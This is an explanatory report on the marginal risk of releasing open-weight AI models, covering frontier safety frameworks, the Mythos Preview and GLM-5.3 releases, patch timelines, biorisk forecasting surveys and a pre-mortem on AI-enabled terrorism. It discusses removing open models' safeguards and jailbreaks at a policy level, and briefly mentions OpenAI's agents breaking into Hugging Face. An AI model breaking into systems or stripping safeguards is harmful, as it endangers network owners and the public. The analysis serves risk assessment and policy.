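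Whether a closed model counts as an existing tool depends on the request. It probably does for planning a crude attack, and an open model of similar ability adds little. It may not for building a browser exploit, because Anthropic and OpenAI guard that ability much more strictly. Developers who say attackers "already have" an ability should say which service provides it and how often that service refuses.

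### Small additions and large sums

Small increases can add up over a series of releases, as OpenAI recognised when it published gpt-oss, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning. If each new open model raised the number of successful attacks by 5%, 14 releases would almost double it.

Developers could compare every model with the tools that existed on a fixed date, such as the end of 2024, instead of the latest tools. That would show the full increase since that date, but it would attribute earlier developers' contributions to the latest one. Comparing with the latest tools is reasonable for a company that wants to know what its own release will change. But a government that has to protect hospitals needs to know the total increase, which developers have little reason to calculate.

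A release isn't acceptable just because it adds little harm. If open models already do more damage than the public would tolerate, releasing another equally harmful one is hard to defend. But a model that adds some risk might be worth releasing if it helps enough researchers and small companies.

### Two replies

People who favour open release also argue that defenders benefit, as Hugging Face did from GLM-5.2. This argument doesn't depend on marginal risk being small. Zhang is doubtful about it for hacking, because an attacker needs only one working exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them. AI tools are also still too unreliable for defenders to trust them inside the systems that attackers most want to reach. He cites early polling of experts that suggests attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. However, a single patch can protect millions of computers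 at once, so the balance between attackers and defenders probably depends on whether the software updates itself.

The other reply is that one company's restraint changes little if its rivals publish. This is partly right, because if an equally dangerous open model would appear in four months anyway, holding this one back prevents only about four months of added harm. But every developer can make the same calculation, and if they all act on it, an ability they could together have kept private for years becomes public almost at once. Governments are better placed than companies to solve this coordination problem. The cutbacks at Moonshot and Tencent, and Alibaba's decision to withhold weights, all came around the time Beijing proposed an export ban. A developer's claim that others will publish regardless is now less convincing.

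### The argument inside safety frameworks

Many developers have written policies, usually called frontier safety frameworks, that say what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. At least 12 companies had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier, according to Bengio and colleagues. Zhang describes the frameworks as sets of if-then commitments. If a model crosses a threshold in an area such as hacking, the company must add particular safeguards, and above a high enough threshold it may not release the model publicly. He gives Mythos Preview as an example. Nearly all the frameworks set thresholds for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few companies have had to make a real sacrifice to follow their frameworks, so nobody knows how well they would work in that situation.

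Companies have included marginal risk in these policies in two ways. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to loosen its safeguards if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, judge that loosening wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards would also have to remain more protective than the rival's. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, tied its most serious threshold to whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Companies often revise these documents, so the wording may change, but the reasoning is likely to remain.

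Both clauses have a weakness when open-weight models are close to the frontier. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival requires little if the rival's model is open, because anyone can remove that model's safeguards, and almost any precaution is stricter than none. Under a "uniquely" test, a company can publish a dangerous model if another tool would do the same job. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore each stay below the threshold by pointing to the other's model.

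### Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3

Anthropic and Z.ai each had a model that was unusually good at building exploits, and both gave selected security partners access first. Anthropic set no date for wider access to Mythos Preview. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after more safety tests.

Z.ai presented the release as a benefit to defenders and wrote that an open world "must also have an open shield", Axios reports. It said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects at their maintainers' request. Three days after the announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity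 Gains*. OpenAI sells a competing closed model, and its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before.

The decisions differ most in what each company could do next. Anthropic could widen access, withdraw it or change its filters as it learned more. Z.ai could do this only during the two weeks before release, so the delay was useful only if the tests could have led Z.ai to cancel the release, or if the partners repaired something important in the meantime. But Anthropic gave access to only about fifty chosen organisations, which left out nearly everyone who has to defend a network. Open-source maintainers could get help from Z.ai without being chosen.

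### Did defenders use the time?

The lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare if they know what is coming and can use the stronger model. For exploit building, the lag was about 143 days, from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to the end of August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights. Z.ai's delay accounts for 14 of those days.

How much developers could fix in 143 days depends on the software. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, so their makers had time for about 20 rounds of repairs, and Z.ai's delay alone allowed two more. Developers of industrial control software take slightly longer than 143 days on average to produce a patch, so a flaw reported to them on the first day would typically still have been unpatched when the weights were released.

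Software makers seem to have used the delay. The firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed more flaws than expected, though people had checked only a small part of what the model reported. There is less evidence that the owners of ordinary systems prepared. The attackers who used GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek in August and September got in through poor passwords and old published flaws, many of which the victims could have fixed without a frontier model. More delay would probably have done little for these victims. Delay helps people who depend on a software maker that fixes flaws quickly and sends out the fixes automatically.

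### Scrutiny by distance from the frontier

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, proposed rules for publishing the strongest open models. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, would grade the scrutiny of a release by comparing it with the best closed models:

- A model that exceeds them would need the most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards.
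- A model that equals them would need standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below them would need only simple tests and self-regulation.

This turns marginal risk into a procedure and sensibly leaves most small developers alone. But the grades have no numerical boundaries, and a model's grade can depend on the test. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly ahead of every closed model it was compared with. On ExploitBench, which tests the next part of an attack, it scored 54.4%, far below the 78.0% scored by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

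The frontier also moves, so if closed models improve quickly for a year, a new open model as dangerous as GLM-5.3 would fall into the lightest grade, even though hospitals might be no better defended than before. Tse and colleagues have other rules that partly deal with this. They want developers to test the most dangerous version that a well-resourced attacker could make from the weights, to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, and to review periodically whether many small increases have added up. They also want developers to suspend the release of any model that crosses one of their red lines.

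Their thresholds also depend on how well a society could withstand the harm, so the same model might be acceptable in one place and not in another. That makes sense for a service that a company can offer country by country. But released weights are available everywhere at once, so a cautious developer would have to consider the least prepared country that attackers could target. The proposal uses the delayed release of GLM-5.3 as its example of good practice. Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, helped write the proposal, and Casper was among the outside experts who gave feedback.

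### What forecasters expect from biology

Developers deciding whether to release model weights have little data on the worst harms, so they rely partly on expert judgement. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with good forecasting records about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

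In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4% if developers also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required synthetic DNA companies to screen their customers and orders, which would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. The AI safeguards included keeping the weights of frontier models closed, since jailbreak protections are of little use once people can alter the model. The combined estimate doesn't show how much of the benefit came from closed weights and how much from screening. This matters because screening DNA orders works just as well against someone who uses an open model.

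Counting epidemics can't show whether these forecasts are right. If the true risk were 1.5% a year, there would be a 98.5% chance of no such epidemic in 2028, and it would take about 200 years without one to rule out that figure with 95% confidence. The forecasters' intermediate predictions are easier to check. Most expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

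Forecasters made the opposite mistake about what people could do with the models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), to predict the result of Hong and colleagues' 2025 laboratory trial with novices.

| Median forecast of novices finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
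|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for beginners. The groups were small, so the ranking may not hold in general. But people who underestimate a model's test scores and overestimate its practical help could easily judge a release to be safer or riskier than it is.

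Learning the result had a modest effect. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The middle half of the estimates in the first survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasts in the earlier study had suggested that the risk would rise to 1.5% once AI matched the virologists. AI had already matched them when Parry and colleagues ran their survey, yet the median was still 0.3%. Although the two studies asked different people and defined an outbreak slightly differently, forecasters seem to give more weight to an ability when they imagine it than after it has arrived.

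Repeating the trial would be the best check available. The forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to finish the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If 25% finished with AI and only 5% without, they would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%. A third group using an open-weight model would show directly how much a release adds, which the forecasts about closed models cannot do.

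### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026), published through Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October, makes nine predictions about how the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack will happen. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and work out why, and here the researchers imagined that an attack had already happened. The predictions are the judgements of a few people who work on the subject, based on the available evidence, whereas the biology surveys at least averaged the views of dozens.

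Casper told Harvard Gazette that a major event means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, similar to the thresholds in some AI laws. He expects such an attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack that relied on a well-guarded closed model would prove him wrong. The forecast could be hard to check because investigators would have to find out which model the attackers used, and developers have no records of how people use private copies. People might also decide that a closed model's safeguards had been poor only because the attack succeeded, so somebody should rank the safeguards beforehand. The forecast covers only terrorism, so a theft of billions from a cryptocurrency exchange wouldn't count, even if the thieves relied heavily on AI.

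Predictions of this kind describe how an attack would happen but not when, so a year without one neither supports nor refutes them. Casper thinks, though, that there are credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel when a major government will restrict the release of a model. That question is much easier to settle because a government's order has a date.

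Casper said open models stay about six months behind frontier models, so one may match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. To match Mythos 5 on ExploitBench, an open model would have to score more than 23 points higher than GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 gained 30 points over its predecessor in two months, but since then several Chinese developers have begun to hold such abilities back.
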